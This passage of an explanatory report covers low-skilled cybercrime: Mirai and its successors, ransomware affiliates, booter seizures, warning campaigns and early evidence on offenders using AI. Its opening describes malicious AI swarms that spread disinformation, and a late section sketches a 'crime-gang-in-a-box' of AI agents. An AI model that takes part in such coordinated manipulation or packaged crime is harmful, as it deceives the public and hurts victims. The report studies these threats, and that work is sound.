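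The same change makes bots harder to count. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), a research survey, describes detectors that were more than 98% accurate on traditional bots, but bots became harder to tell from people as they used more capable language models. Varied wording removes one of the detectors' best clues, as it does for spam filters, so they must rely more on timing and on connections between accounts.

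Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect a further step, in which groups of AI agents cooperate and adapt to the people around them. They warn about what the technology makes possible and add that its effect will depend on platforms, markets, the media and politicians. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) proposes a stricter definition of a swarm, in which the agents must keep partly stable identities or roles, share information, adjust to feedback and pursue a common goal with some independence. Many accounts managed by one person using AI don't necessarily meet this definition.

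By that definition, the publishing system in the NATO center's experiment wasn't a swarm either, because it followed a list of prompts and didn't react to anyone. The October 2026 paper finds that the components of swarms, including memory and adaptive planning, are already emerging, but that nobody has yet proven that fully autonomous swarms are widely used. Detectors often err, so the lack of proof is weak evidence that such swarms are rare.

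## When have shared tools let amateurs do severe damage?

On October 21, 2016, many people could not reach Amazon, Netflix, PayPal or Twitter for several hours. The attackers, at least one of whom was a minor, used a botnet that ran on free code and were trying to disconnect PlayStation players. The attack suggests that amateurs with borrowed tools can be more than a nuisance, so it matters how much of the damage came from the tool and how much from the people who used it.

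### Mirai before its release

The code, called Mirai, took over home routers, cameras and other household devices. It scanned the internet at random for devices and tried 64 widely known factory-set username and password combinations, so its operators didn't have to find or persuade any victims themselves. *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* (Bursztein) reports that Mirai started from a single machine on August 1, 2016, and doubled in size every 76 minutes in its first hours. At that rate, one machine becomes about 65,000 after 16 doublings, or about 20 hours, which is close to the number Mirai had infected by the end of its first day.

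In December 2017, Josiah White, 20, and Paras Jha and Dalton Norman, both 21, pleaded guilty to conspiring to operate the Mirai botnet, according to the U.S. Justice Department. Jha was a student at Rutgers University and also admitted attacking its network. The three were young, but they had built the tool, so they weren't amateurs.

In September 2016, attackers used Mirai to send 623 gigabits of traffic per second to the journalist Brian Krebs's blog, about 750 times as much as Karami and McCoy had bought from TwBooter three years earlier. Akamai, which had been protecting the blog, withdrew its support. Attackers also used Mirai against OVH, a large French hosting company, apparently because it hosted servers for the game Minecraft.

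On September 30 someone using the name Anna-senpai, later identified as Jha, posted the source code on a hacking forum.

### What the copycats did with the code

Researchers then found 33 sets of control servers that shared no infrastructure. Fewer than 33 groups probably ran them, because several sets attacked the same targets. Together the botnets peaked at more than 600,000 devices in November, but Bursztein notes that very few grew large enough to take down a major website.

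Programming skill doesn't seem to have determined which Mirai botnets grew. The largest botnet of the period, by a rough measure of size, was run by operators who showed no sign of having improved the malware. Another group, which kept adding passwords to reach more kinds of device, ranked only 19th. The released code was good enough to use unchanged, but its users still had to set up control servers and keep them running. That took some effort, since Mirai attacks, probably from rivals, targeted 47 of the 484 control server addresses.

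The copycats didn't attack especially often either. Over five months, researchers who monitored the Mirai botnets recorded 15,194 attack commands, or about 3,000 a month, though they will have missed some. The booter Asylum Stresser had averaged almost 27,000 a month.

### The attack on Dyn

Dyn, a company in New Hampshire, ran servers that translated its customers' website names into the numerical addresses computers use to find them. Its customers included PlayStation's online service and many of the best-known sites in the United States. According to the U.S. Justice Department, the attackers had built a variant of Mirai to take the PlayStation Network offline for a sustained period. They flooded the Dyn servers that handled PlayStation's addresses, and everyone else who relied on those servers lost service too.

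Sony estimated that it lost about $2.7 million in net revenue, Infosecurity Magazine reports. There is no reliable total for the others. The same article says the young man who later pleaded guilty had worked with others to build and run at least one botnet since about 2015, before Mirai existed. So he had some experience, but nobody has established whether he could have written anything like Mirai.

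Even so, this is probably the strongest case of free code causing severe harm. The attack came three weeks after the release, and researchers traced it to the large botnet running the code more or less unchanged. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* concludes that "novice malicious techniques" can take over enough cheap devices to threaten some of the best-defended targets. The technique of trying factory passwords was simple, but three people first had to turn it into software that worked on a huge scale. Someone with the idea but not the code would have had much more to do.

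The other famous attacks of that autumn involved more skill. Daniel Kaye, a 29-year-old who sold hacking services, added a new way to break into routers to his version of Mirai. He later confessed that a Liberian internet provider had paid him $10,000 to attack its competitors. Hiring him let the provider attack them without technical skill of its own. One competitor, Lonestar Cell, suffered 616 attacks, more than any other Mirai victim.

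Kaye also accidentally knocked out 900,000 routers belonging to Deutsche Telekom customers. He had wanted to add them to his botnet unnoticed, but his software was faulty and they stopped working. It seems the Dyn attackers did not intend the outage they caused either. An attacker with a petty motive can therefore do far more harm than the motive would suggest.

### From Mirai to the record attacks of 2025 and 2026

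Botnets descended from Mirai kept appearing. The agents who had pursued its authors went after their successors, and one operator, Schuchman, had pleaded guilty by September 2019, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2019). The largest floods then grew about 50-fold in nine years:

| Attack | Date | Peak traffic (gigabits per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Test attack bought from TwBooter | 2013 | 0.8 |
| Mirai on Krebs's blog | September 2016 | 623 |
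| A new botnet on Krebs's blog | May 2025 | 6,300 |
| Aisuru | Third quarter of 2025 | 29,700 |
| Aisuru and Kimwolf | November 2025 | 31,400 |

The two highest figures come from Cloudflare, a company that filters attack traffic for its customers. Cloudflare (2025) estimated that Aisuru controlled one to four million devices. According to Security Affairs' *Record-breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack hits in November 2025, stopped by Cloudflare*, the record attack in November lasted 35 seconds, and Cloudflare's automatic systems blocked it.

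Other attacks from Kimwolf, the botnet in the Ottawa case, did cause losses. In *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint*, the federal agent Elliott Peterson (2026) describes Kimwolf as built on the Mirai code of 2016. One financial company put its losses at more than $4 million, and several others lost tens of thousands of dollars.

The suspects are again young. Peterson believes "a team of young men" ran the botnet, and KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that the main suspects were a 22-year-old Canadian and a 15-year-old in Germany. The Canadian faces charges but hasn't been convicted. In August 2025, US prosecutors charged a 22-year-old from Oregon with running Rapper Bot, a botnet that knocked X offline that March, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Tag Archives*.

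These operators were young and started from old, shared code, but they were not amateurs, because they also did skilled work of their own. Kimwolf's developers found a way to reach devices inside home networks, which the router normally shields from outsiders. No earlier botnet of this kind had done that. Several competing botnets copied the method soon after it became known.

The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Alaska, alleges in *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) that the operators of Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets sold access to other criminals. The four botnets had infected more than three million devices and issued over 316,000 attack commands. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that at least one of the booters that authorities seized in April 2026 had worked with Kimwolf. That booter's customers may therefore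 have been able to use part of a record-breaking botnet without knowing it existed. The published documents don't show which customers ordered the costliest attacks, or how skilled those customers were.

The authorities took down much of the four botnets' infrastructure in March 2026. Cloudflare (2026) blocked 935 attacks above 1,000 gigabits per second in the first half of the year, about 130 in the first quarter and 805 in the second. In the third quarter it blocked 251, and it suggests that the March operation may be the reason for the drop. The sixfold rise from the first quarter to the second makes that doubtful, or at least means that other botnets and methods made up for the loss for a while.

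Mirai's code is still in use ten years after its release. In August 2026 Cloudflare blocked 57 petabytes of traffic that it classified as Mirai's, about a fifth of all the traffic it blocked at the network level that quarter. Most attacks of any kind remain small, though even a small one can overwhelm an unprotected website. Of the 18.2 million attacks that Cloudflare counted in the quarter, 98% stayed below one gigabit per second, and only about one in 72,500 exceeded 1,000 gigabits per second.

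### Are ransomware affiliates amateurs?

Ransomware as a service leaves much more work to the user than a booter does. The developers write the program, host the payment page, and run the website where they threaten to publish stolen data. The users, called affiliates, break into the organization, copy its data and run the program. They keep most of the ransom. Their share was 80% at LockBit, which was the most active of these groups for some years.

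An affiliate who couldn't write ransomware is an amateur by the definition used so far, but may be very good at breaking into networks. Others buy access from specialists in breaking in. It makes more sense to judge an affiliate's skill at each stage of an attack than overall.

Leaks from Conti, a Russian-speaking group, show how an organization can make use of people with modest skills. In 2021 an unhappy affiliate published its training material, which took recruits through the stages of an attack. In early 2022, after Conti declared support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, someone leaked tens of thousands of its internal messages. They describe coders, testers, recruiters and managers, many of them on a monthly wage. This fits Lusthaus's account of an industry made up of firm-like groups. Beginners at Conti had colleagues they could ask for help, unlike someone who just downloads a tool.

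Police records on LockBit show more clearly how affiliates fared. Britain's National Crime Agency, which led an operation against the group in February 2024, identified 194 affiliates. It found that 148 had prepared attacks and 119 had negotiated with victims, but 39 of the negotiators apparently never received a ransom. At most 80 were therefore paid, so about six in ten earned nothing from LockBit. Some may have joined shortly before the operation or worked mainly for other groups. Still, access to one of the best-known ransomware programs didn't guarantee an income, much as joining a pharmacy program hadn't for most spammers.

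A hospital whose files are locked has to cancel appointments whether or not the affiliate ever gets paid.

Ransomware has also leaked to people outside these groups. Babuk's source code leaked in 2021, and LockBit's builder, a program that produces ready-to-use copies of the ransomware, leaked in 2022. The security company SentinelOne later traced ten families of ransomware to Babuk's code. In 2023 Kaspersky, another security company, found that 312 of the 396 LockBit samples it examined came from leaked builders.

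Some of these samples may have been made for testing rather than used in attacks. But people clearly used the leaked tools, and they no longer had to give the developers a share of the proceeds or win their approval. Users of a builder still had to break into a victim's network and negotiate themselves. People who could already break in, including established groups, therefore had the most to gain.

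The costliest attacks depended heavily on the choice of target. In February 2024 an affiliate of the BlackCat group used a stolen login to enter Change Healthcare through a remote access portal that didn't require a second proof of identity. The company processes a large share of American medical claims, so pharmacies and clinics across the country had trouble getting paid for weeks. The attack also exposed data on around 190 million people. Change Healthcare paid $22 million in bitcoin, and the affiliate then complained that BlackCat's operators, who supplied the tool, had kept all of it.

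The attacker got in through a weak login, and the attack had national consequences because of the company's central position. The service provided the locking program, a name victims already feared, and a way to collect a large ransom. Ready-made ransomware therefore seems to have done less to turn beginners into intruders than to increase the damage that capable intruders do.

Ransomware remains a large business, though it doesn't grow every year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, first estimated payments at about $814 million in 2024, down from $1.25 billion in 2023. These figures are minimums, because investigators keep finding more payment addresses. They also exclude repairs and lost business, which can cost far more than the ransom.

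### Students and teenagers behind large breaches

PowerSchool sells software that thousands of North American schools use to keep their records. In 2024 a college student in Massachusetts got into its network with a contractor's login and copied data on more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers. PowerSchool then received a demand for about $2.85 million in bitcoin and paid a ransom. The student, who was 19 when he was charged, pleaded guilty in 2025 and was sentenced to four years in prison and ordered to repay about $14 million.

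The student needed a valid login, enough familiarity with the system to find and export the records, and some idea of how to extort a company. Using the login took no rare technical skill, and no ready-made attack program seems to have been decisive. The breach was so large because PowerSchool had given one support account access to the records of thousands of schools.

A ready-made tool played a larger part in the 2015 attack on TalkTalk, a British telephone and internet company. A 17-year-old used existing hacking software to find a weakness in the company's website and shared the discovery online. Attackers took personal data on about 157,000 customers, and TalkTalk estimated its costs at tens of millions of pounds. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, found that the weakness was a well-known type and that a fix for the affected software had been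 available for more than three years. The hacking tool saved the boy from having to search for the weakness by hand, but it worked only because TalkTalk had left the weakness unfixed.

The group Lapsus$ relied more on people than on programs, often tricking employees and phone companies into giving it access or looking for insiders it could pay. This takes nerve, persistence and a talent for persuasion, but not the ability to program. In 2023 a London jury found that two of its members, aged 17 and 18, had taken part in a series of attacks whose victims included Nvidia, Uber and Rockstar Games. (The 18-year-old was unfit to stand trial, so the jury decided only whether he had done what prosecutors alleged.)

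These cases are a biased sample, because convictions cover only offenders whom police caught, and inexperienced offenders are presumably easier to catch. A careless offender may still be technically skilled. The complaint against the Kimwolf suspect indicates that he did little to separate his real identity from his online one, yet it accuses him of helping to build one of the most powerful botnets on record.

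### When a low-skilled user can do great harm

The damage usually depends more on the target than on the user's skill. The same flood of traffic that interrupts a game on a home connection can take down dozens of large companies if it hits a supplier they all use. Dyn, Change Healthcare and PowerSchool each served many other organizations, and attackers got into the last two through a single login. An amateur may hit such a target without recognizing it, as the people who wanted to disconnect PlayStation players probably did.

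For an amateur to do severe damage, the tool also has to handle the step that would otherwise limit it. Mirai spread by itself, so a larger botnet didn't take proportionally more effort. A phishing kit, by contrast, captures passwords only from people its user brings to the page. Rented tools can have a similar effect to self-spreading ones if the operator has already built a huge network that customers can direct.

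The damage an amateur can do also depends on which stages of an attack the tool leaves to the user. Denial-of-service attacks are the clearest cases of severe harm by people with little skill, partly because the attacker doesn't need to collect a payment. For extortion, cryptocurrency made payment easier, and ransomware services took over much of the remaining work. The affiliates who used these services still had to break in themselves or pay someone else to do it.

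These conditions rarely come together, but with enough users they probably will at some point. Suppose, for illustration, that each user of a tool independently has a one in 20,000 chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster that year is about 0.5% with 100 users and 63% with 20,000. A widely used tool can therefore be dangerous even if nearly all of its users do only minor harm.

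An operator can lower these odds, and sometimes has a selfish reason to. Rapper Bot's operators allegedly kept their botnet from ever attacking KrebsOnSecurity, to avoid police attention. Aisuru's operators began renting out infected devices to people who wanted to disguise their internet traffic, which was more profitable and drew less attention. In messages that Peterson attributes to the Kimwolf suspect, the writer considered removing the attack functions because every attack made the devices useless to these customers. Mirai's code is published, so no operator controls which targets its users attack.

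## What has reduced abuse by users of bought tools?

Mirai's published code cannot be withdrawn, but a booter also needs a web address that customers can find, servers to send the traffic, a way to take payments, and a steady supply of new customers. Police and companies have acted against each of these. Several research groups count denial-of-service attacks continuously, so there is better evidence on what worked against booters than against most other bought tools.

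### Seizing the websites

On December 14, 2022, the FBI, working with British and Dutch police, seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then operating. On May 5, 2023, the authorities seized another 13 addresses belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had come back after the December seizures. Vu and colleagues cooperated with the police and measured what followed.

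A seizure of this kind sends visitors to a police notice but doesn't necessarily affect the servers behind the site, so the operator can register a new address and carry on. After the December seizures, 25 of the 48 booters returned, half of them within 19 hours. Most of the new addresses differed from the old ones mainly in the ending, such as .net instead of .com. The other 23 never came back, and two of their operators openly gave up and tried to sell their code or find freelance work.

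All 11 booters returned after the May seizures, half of them within 42 hours. Operators had become quicker at setting up replacements, and the median time from registering a new address to having a working site fell from eight hours to two. They had also begun to move their addresses out of reach of US authorities. American companies had registered 88% of the addresses seized in December, but only 69% of those seized in May.

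Most customers did not move to the replacement sites. The seized sites received 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day before December, while their replacements settled at about 5,000. Vu and colleagues report a drop of 80% to 90%, though the drop calculated from these rounded figures is 75% to 80%. The May seizures cut visits to the replacements by another 70%, but this time traffic recovered within two weeks.

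These figures cover only the seized sites, their replacements and a few police decoys. A customer who moved to any other booter would disappear from the figures but could still order just as many attacks, so we need attack data to tell whether the seizures protected anyone.

### Did the number of attacks fall?

Vu and colleagues used a method called an interrupted time series, which compares the number of attacks after an event with the number that the earlier pattern would predict. They fitted a model to two years of weekly counts, with terms for the long-term trend and the time of year. They then added a term for the event, which equals 1 in the weeks when it may have had an effect and 0 in all others. In simplified form:

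log(expected attacks) = trend + season + *c* × event

Because the model uses logarithms, the event multiplies the expected number of attacks by *e*^*c*, a percentage change of 100 × (*e*^*c* − 1). For the Hopscotch decoys, *c* was −0.499 after the December seizures. Since *e*^−0.499 is about 0.61, attacks were about 39% below the expected level. For the booters' own figures, *c* was −0.138, which means a fall of about 13%.

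The same conversion gives these results for all four sources. Netscout's figures distinguish attacks over UDP, the internet protocol that booters usually exploit for amplification, from attacks over TCP:

| Source | After the December 2022 seizures | Christmas 2021 (no seizures) | After the May 2023 seizures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | −39%* | −37%* | +27% |
| AmpPot | −43%* | +24% | −33% |
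| Netscout, UDP | −16%* | −18%* | +3% |
| Netscout, TCP | −1% | −20%* | +3% |
| Booters' own figures | −13%* | −9% | 0% |

(An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.)

All four sources show a significant fall in December 2022, at least in the attacks that booters typically carry out. The fall lasted about six weeks at most. Its size is uncertain, especially for the decoys, where the margin of error for Hopscotch runs from a 3% fall to a 62% fall.

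It is also uncertain how much of the fall the seizures caused. Several measurements show that attacks often decline around Christmas, and police like to act just before then because they expect more gaming and more attacks during the holidays. Hopscotch and Netscout recorded nearly the same fall in UDP attacks in 2021, when there were no such seizures. The data include only two Christmases, and the model has a separate term for each, so it has no ordinary Christmas as a baseline.

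AmpPot provides the best evidence that the seizures themselves had an effect, since it recorded no fall in 2021. Netscout's UDP count also dropped to its lowest level after the seizures. Vu and colleagues conclude that the seizures probably contributed to the fall, but they treat the measured fall as an upper bound on the seizures' effect.

The May seizures had no significant effect in any source. They may still have had some effect, because AmpPot's result is compatible with anything from a 58% fall in attacks to a 9% rise. But Hopscotch showed a rise, and the two steadier sources barely changed. The police seized far fewer booters this time, and the two largest, which accounted for over half of the attacks booters reported, survived both rounds.

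Even if the December seizures caused the whole fall in attacks, 13% to 43% for six weeks, they prevented only 1.5% to 5% of a year's attacks, assuming that attacks would otherwise have been steady. The benefit is greater if attacks do more harm than usual in those weeks, such as during an exam period.

### Closing the place where customers looked

Earlier actions seem to have had longer effects. In *Booting the booters*, Collier and colleagues used the same method on attacks from June 2016 to April 2019 and found five periods in which attacks fell well below the expected level:

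| Event at the start of the period | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Hack Forums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| A British court sentences a man linked to vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police arrest the alleged operators of Webstresser and seize its address, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| A US court sentences one of Mirai's authors, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
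| The FBI seizes 15 booter addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

The researchers looked for unusual falls in attacks first and then matched them to events, which makes it easier to mistake a chance dip for an effect. The statistical tests therefore look more convincing than they should. But differences between countries support some of the matches. After the Webstresser arrests, attacks fell in the United States and Germany but not significantly in Russia, where operators and users have little reason to fear extradition. Attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146%, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

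The longest fall in attacks followed the closure of a busy section for booters on Hack Forums, a large English-language forum. The forum's owner closed the section after a phone call from an FBI agent. This took no servers offline, but operators lost their main place to advertise, and customers could no longer compare services there. A replacement forum attracted almost 800 members but closed in April 2018, and later ones failed to catch on. The trade split up into small chat channels, most of them devoted to a single booter.

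The section closed a week after the attack on Dyn and seven weeks after the arrest of vDOS's alleged operators, so fear of the police may have contributed to the fall. But a forum is harder to replace than a web address, because many buyers and sellers must choose the same forum for it to be useful. That would explain why the trade never regained a common meeting place, even though the number of attacks recovered.

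The FBI's seizures in December 2018 closed two of the three largest booters. Much of the business moved to the third, which soon carried out about 60% of the attacks that booters reported. Growth resumed in March 2019, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name.

A separate study found less benefit for victims. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) describes measurements at two internet providers and an exchange where networks swap traffic. After the seizures, traffic sent to the badly configured machines that amplify attacks fell significantly, but the traffic those machines sent on to victims didn't. Collier and colleagues suggest that this team missed part of the effect because it studied only a few months and ignored seasonal changes.

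Another possible explanation comes from their own results, which show that attacks had already been about 40% below the expected level for the eight weeks before the FBI acted. A comparison of the weeks just before and just after the seizures would therefore show little change, even if attacks stayed well below the long-term trend. The earlier drop also means that the seizures may have prolonged a slump that had begun for other reasons.

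### Arrests and the people who run the servers

Most arrests had no measurable effect on the number of attacks. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing*, counted 45 arrests in five campaigns between 2016 and 2018. Three campaigns, with 38 of the arrests, made no significant difference. In chat channels, booter users told one another that the FBI didn't care about attacks on someone's home connection, or had no power in their country. Operators outside the United States and Europe felt fairly safe, and the operators interviewed assumed that people who got caught had made mistakes they themselves would avoid.

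The two campaigns that coincided with a fall, one against Webstresser and the other in December 2018, also removed services that other booters depended on. One booter operator told the researchers that 70% of the site's attack capacity came from other booters.

Few people are willing and able to manage attack servers, so discouraging those who do can reduce abuse. Some were easy to discourage. Several quit after the FBI's action in 2018, and one told Collier and colleagues that such tedious work was no longer worth the risk. An operator who loses a web address can buy another within hours, but replacing someone who understands the servers takes longer. After one booter lost its server manager, a chat message described it as crumbling and unable to recover.

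The evidence comes from interviews with nine operators and a selection of chat messages, so it can't show how many managers left or how long they stayed away. But it helps explain why seizing a domain can end one booter and delay another by only a day. The outcome probably depends on whether the person running the booter still wants the job.

### Warning people before they buy

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that appeared when people in the UK searched for terms related to booters. The adverts targeted users aged 16 to 24 and told them that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds.

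Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American targets, using an index set to 100 for both countries in June 2016. During 2017 the trend line had a slope of 3.2 for the United Kingdom and 5.3 for the United States. While the adverts ran, attacks on the United Kingdom stopped growing (a slope of −0.1), but attacks on the United States grew faster than before (a slope of 6.8). Attacks on the United Kingdom began growing again within a few months of the end of the campaign.

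The adverts seem to have stopped the number of attacks from growing without reducing it. This would make sense if they mainly discouraged newcomers, since someone who already has a booter account doesn't need to search for one. An officer at the agency said a warning could help even if nobody clicked on it, because it showed beginners that the police were paying attention.

Comparing countries in this way works only if many attackers choose targets in their own country. That is plausible for gamers, because games tend to match players who live near each other. But this was one campaign in one country. The agency was also visiting young people at home and running workshops during this period (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023, *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*). These measures may have caused part or all of the change.

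Moneva and Leukfeldt tested the idea again with seven campaigns in the Netherlands, Denmark, Finland, Norway, Portugal and Sweden in 2021 and 2022. They used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in attacks in a country with adverts and subtracts the change over the same period in similar countries without them. This avoids mistaking a rise or fall across all of Europe for an effect of the adverts.

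Five of the seven campaigns had no significant effect. In Portugal, attacks were 36% lower than the comparison predicted, but during the second Dutch campaign they were 30% higher. There is no obvious reason why a warning would prevent a third of attacks in one country and encourage them in another, so at least one of the two results is more likely due to chance. Even if none of the campaigns had any effect, seven independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one significant result about 30% of the time.

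The study was also too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. For Sweden, the estimate was a 3% rise, with a margin of error from a fall of about 31% to a rise of about 55%. Foreign attackers make an effect even harder to detect. In an unpublished analysis of one booter's records that Moneva and Leukfeldt cite, 48% of the attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands. If adverts stopped a fifth of those domestic attacks, total attacks on Dutch targets would fall by only about 10%, which the study probably could not have detected.

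The later campaigns therefore weaken the case for adverts without disproving the British result. The British adverts threatened legal consequences, while some of the later ones appealed to friendship, for example by asking readers whether they wanted to spoil a game for their friends. Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon found that these social messages attracted more engagement than other kinds. However, clicking on a message shows interest in it but doesn't show that the person changed their plans.

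The National Crime Agency has since tried to keep booters out of search results altogether, sending Google at least 25 removal requests between April and August 2024. Vu and colleagues report that booters have now almost disappeared from search engines, and that the first pages of results are mostly news, takedowns and legal information. A beginner can still find a booter through a chat channel, but has to know where to look.

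### Booters run by the police

Before the December 2022 seizures, the agency also set up websites that looked like ordinary booters. People who registered received a warning instead of a way to launch attacks, and officers visited a few of them. The agency hoped that customers of the seized sites would come to these decoys while looking for a replacement.

The decoys received 7,001 visits in about two months. Their busiest day was December 30, when they received 1,234 visits, about a third as many as the seized booters and their replacements combined. Interest faded within about a week.

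The decoys reached few people directly, but they could affect many more by making booters harder to trust. After the agency announced in March 2023 that it was running such sites, anyone looking for a booter had to consider that the site they found might belong to the police. Police decoys add to what Herley and Florêncio call the tax that cheats impose on buyers.

Vu and colleagues found forum users warning one another about fake booters. They also found far fewer claims that booting was legal, or that the police ignored it, than researchers had found five years earlier. But there were few posts, and the seizures, adverts and arrests of those years could also have changed people's minds, so we can't tell how much the decoys contributed.

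Police now warn far more booter users. As part of Operation PowerOFF, an international campaign, they identified 300 users for further action during a round of seizures in December 2024. In April 2026, they identified and warned 75,000. The attack counts that Vu and colleagues analyzed end in June 2023, so they can't show whether the additional warnings reduced attacks.

### Cutting off payments

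PayPal closed accounts that it linked to booters, which made payment harder for all of those booters' customers at once. Collier and colleagues summarize two studies of the effects. Karami and co-authors found that booters' income fell even though they switched to bitcoin. Brunt, Pandey and McCoy (2017) used the leaked database of the booter vDOS and found that only 11% of the customers who had paid with PayPal went on to pay with bitcoin.

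Many of the other 89% of PayPal customers would have left even without the ban, because most booter customers buy a few attacks and lose interest. vDOS probably remained profitable until its operators were arrested. But the result is consistent with the low share of users who subscribed to Lizard Stresser, which accepted only bitcoin.

A payment ban has an advantage over seizing a web address, because the operator can't undo the ban by registering a new name. The operator can open other accounts, but the payment company can close those too. The ban works less well once customers are used to paying another way. Booters have largely moved from cards and PayPal to cryptocurrency, and paying in bitcoin may be easier for a teenager today than it was ten years ago.

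Sellers of spam-advertised goods were probably even more vulnerable to losing card payments, because their customers were ordinary shoppers, few of whom would have learned to use bitcoin in 2010 to buy pills. A bank that stopped serving an affiliate program could cut off the income of all the program's affiliates, however many botnets they had rented. But the low level of spam in 2012 followed closures of botnets and hosting companies as well as affiliate programs, and we can't tell from the overall figures which mattered most.

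### Making the attacks fail

Defenders can also make a bought attack less effective without knowing who ordered it. Filtering companies do this for websites that pay them, but their services do little to protect gamers at home.

Repairing the machines that amplify attacks would protect everyone. APNIC recommends more effort on this, because a seizure leaves these machines online for other booters to use. Network operators can also block traffic with forged return addresses, which amplification requires. Vu and colleagues write that the industry has worked on this since 2021, and they believe these efforts, together with takedowns and warnings, have held back the market's growth in the short term.

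Attackers can respond by changing methods. From March 2019, the number of attacks that booters reported kept growing, while the number of UDP attacks that decoys recorded had leveled off. Collier and colleagues think that booters were switching to botnets, which need no amplification. Decoys can't record botnet attacks, so a measure that only pushed booters to switch would appear to reduce attacks in the decoy data.

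Botnets are also hard to clean up. Defenders took control of the system that directed Conficker, one of the largest botnets, but millions of machines were still infected years later. The owner of a router or camera may never learn that it is infected and has little reason to replace a device that still works. Taking over the control servers can stop the current operator, but the devices remain vulnerable and another operator can infect them.

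### Casual customers and committed ones

After the December 2022 seizures, the affected booters lost most of their visitors, but attacks recovered within six weeks. Some customers had moved to other services, and small new booters accounted for much of the recovery in the attacks that booters reported. Attacks probably also recovered because the customers who had ordered the most had not given up.

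How successful a measure appears depends on whether we count people, attacks or hours of disruption. TwBooter's records from 2013 show how large the difference could be. If a warning had persuaded half of its 180 gamers to stop, the number of attacks would have fallen by about 39%, but the total attack time by less than 6%, because the gamers' attacks were so short. Removing only the eight privileged users would have cut the number of attacks by about 4% and the attack time by more than half. Both estimates assume that all users were active on the same number of days.

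Casual customers are easier to discourage for several reasons. Many wrongly believe that booters are legal, so they can learn something new from a warning. They have spent little money and learned no skill that they would lose by quitting. Collier and colleagues add that booting has low status even among the people who do it. Users in booters' chat channels mocked it as boring or childish, and most seem to have stayed only a short time.

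Communities with stronger ties may react differently to prison sentences and takedowns. Research cited in *Booting the booters* found that revenue at anonymous drug markets rose after well-publicized prison sentences. People who see themselves as part of a movement, or who depend on the income, have more reason to return after a takedown than a gamer who wanted to win one match.

The two rounds of seizures fit this explanation. The first removed half of the affected booters and most of the visitors. Those who stayed were presumably more committed. When the police seized their booters again five months later, every operator returned, and visitors were back within two weeks. So a third round might achieve even less, unless it reaches people the earlier rounds missed, such as the operators of the two largest booters.

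Some committed people do quit when law enforcement contacts them personally. One former operator told Collier and colleagues that an email from US law enforcement had been enough to make them quit. The operator thought many others, especially younger people, would treat such a message as a second chance. Police can arrest only a few operators, mostly in cooperative countries, but they can email anyone whose address is in a seized database.

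Police can also make booters harder to run and use without eliminating them. After each seizure, operators have to set up a new site, compensate subscribers and persuade them that it isn't a police decoy, while customers have to register again. On the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the researchers who measured both rounds of seizures argue that repeated disruption is worthwhile even though the number of attacks recovers, because it could turn booters from a casual tool for teenagers into a niche service for committed criminals. That would spare many gamers and schools, but it would do less to protect the targets of attackers willing to pay more and search longer.

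## Are low-skilled offenders taking up AI agents?

Police can count a booter's customers by seizing its database, but nobody has a similar list of people who use AI agents for abuse. Researchers rely instead on offenders' forum posts and AI companies' own records. In a 2026 study of forums, Hughes and colleagues found that beginners were getting little out of AI, and they advised governments and companies not to panic. In another 2026 study, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined accounts it had banned and found that the share posing at least a medium risk rose from 33% in one half-year to 56% in the next.

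### A mild and an extreme scenario

Hughes and colleagues describe two ways AI might change cybercrime. They call the milder one "vibercrime", after "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting a model write it. In this scenario, experienced offenders work somewhat faster, though checking the code uses up part of the time they save. More beginners join in and sell fragile products they don't understand, but the trade keeps its present form.

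They call the extreme scenario the "stand-alone complex", a name from the Japanese animated series *Ghost in the Shell*. In it, AI agents do the work that specialists now sell to one another, and someone packages the agents as a "crime-gang-in-a-box" that one person can run for passive income. The buyer would need about as much skill as a booter's customer. Even then, the business couldn't grow forever, because buyers would compete for the same infected machines, servers and victims.

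The scenarios are meant as upper and lower bounds for comparison, not as predictions. Even the mild scenario assumes that AI lowers the skill barrier, so if beginners gain nothing from it, the real effect is smaller than the lower bound.

### What beginners got out of AI

Hughes and colleagues searched a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt". They found 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 10, 2025. Many of these mention AI only in passing. The researchers read 3,203 of them closely: 300 chosen at random, 300 chosen to cover a range of topics, and 2,603 that a language model had flagged as being about AI-assisted coding. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

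The other samples showed that uses of AI other than coding were far more common. Reading only the flagged threads would have wrongly suggested that forum members mostly talked about coding with AI.

The researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had succeeded in using AI to learn to hack or to build working tools. The people who found AI useful could mostly program already, and they used it largely for their day jobs and hobbies. They explained that a user has to know what to ask for and recognize mistakes in the answer. When beginners posted malware they had made with AI, experienced members often mocked it.

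Beginners also had an easier option, because forums were full of scripts that other people had already written and tested. With these ready-made tools available, AI had less to add. Hughes and colleagues add that many newcomers want to belong to a community of hackers, which a chatbot can't offer.

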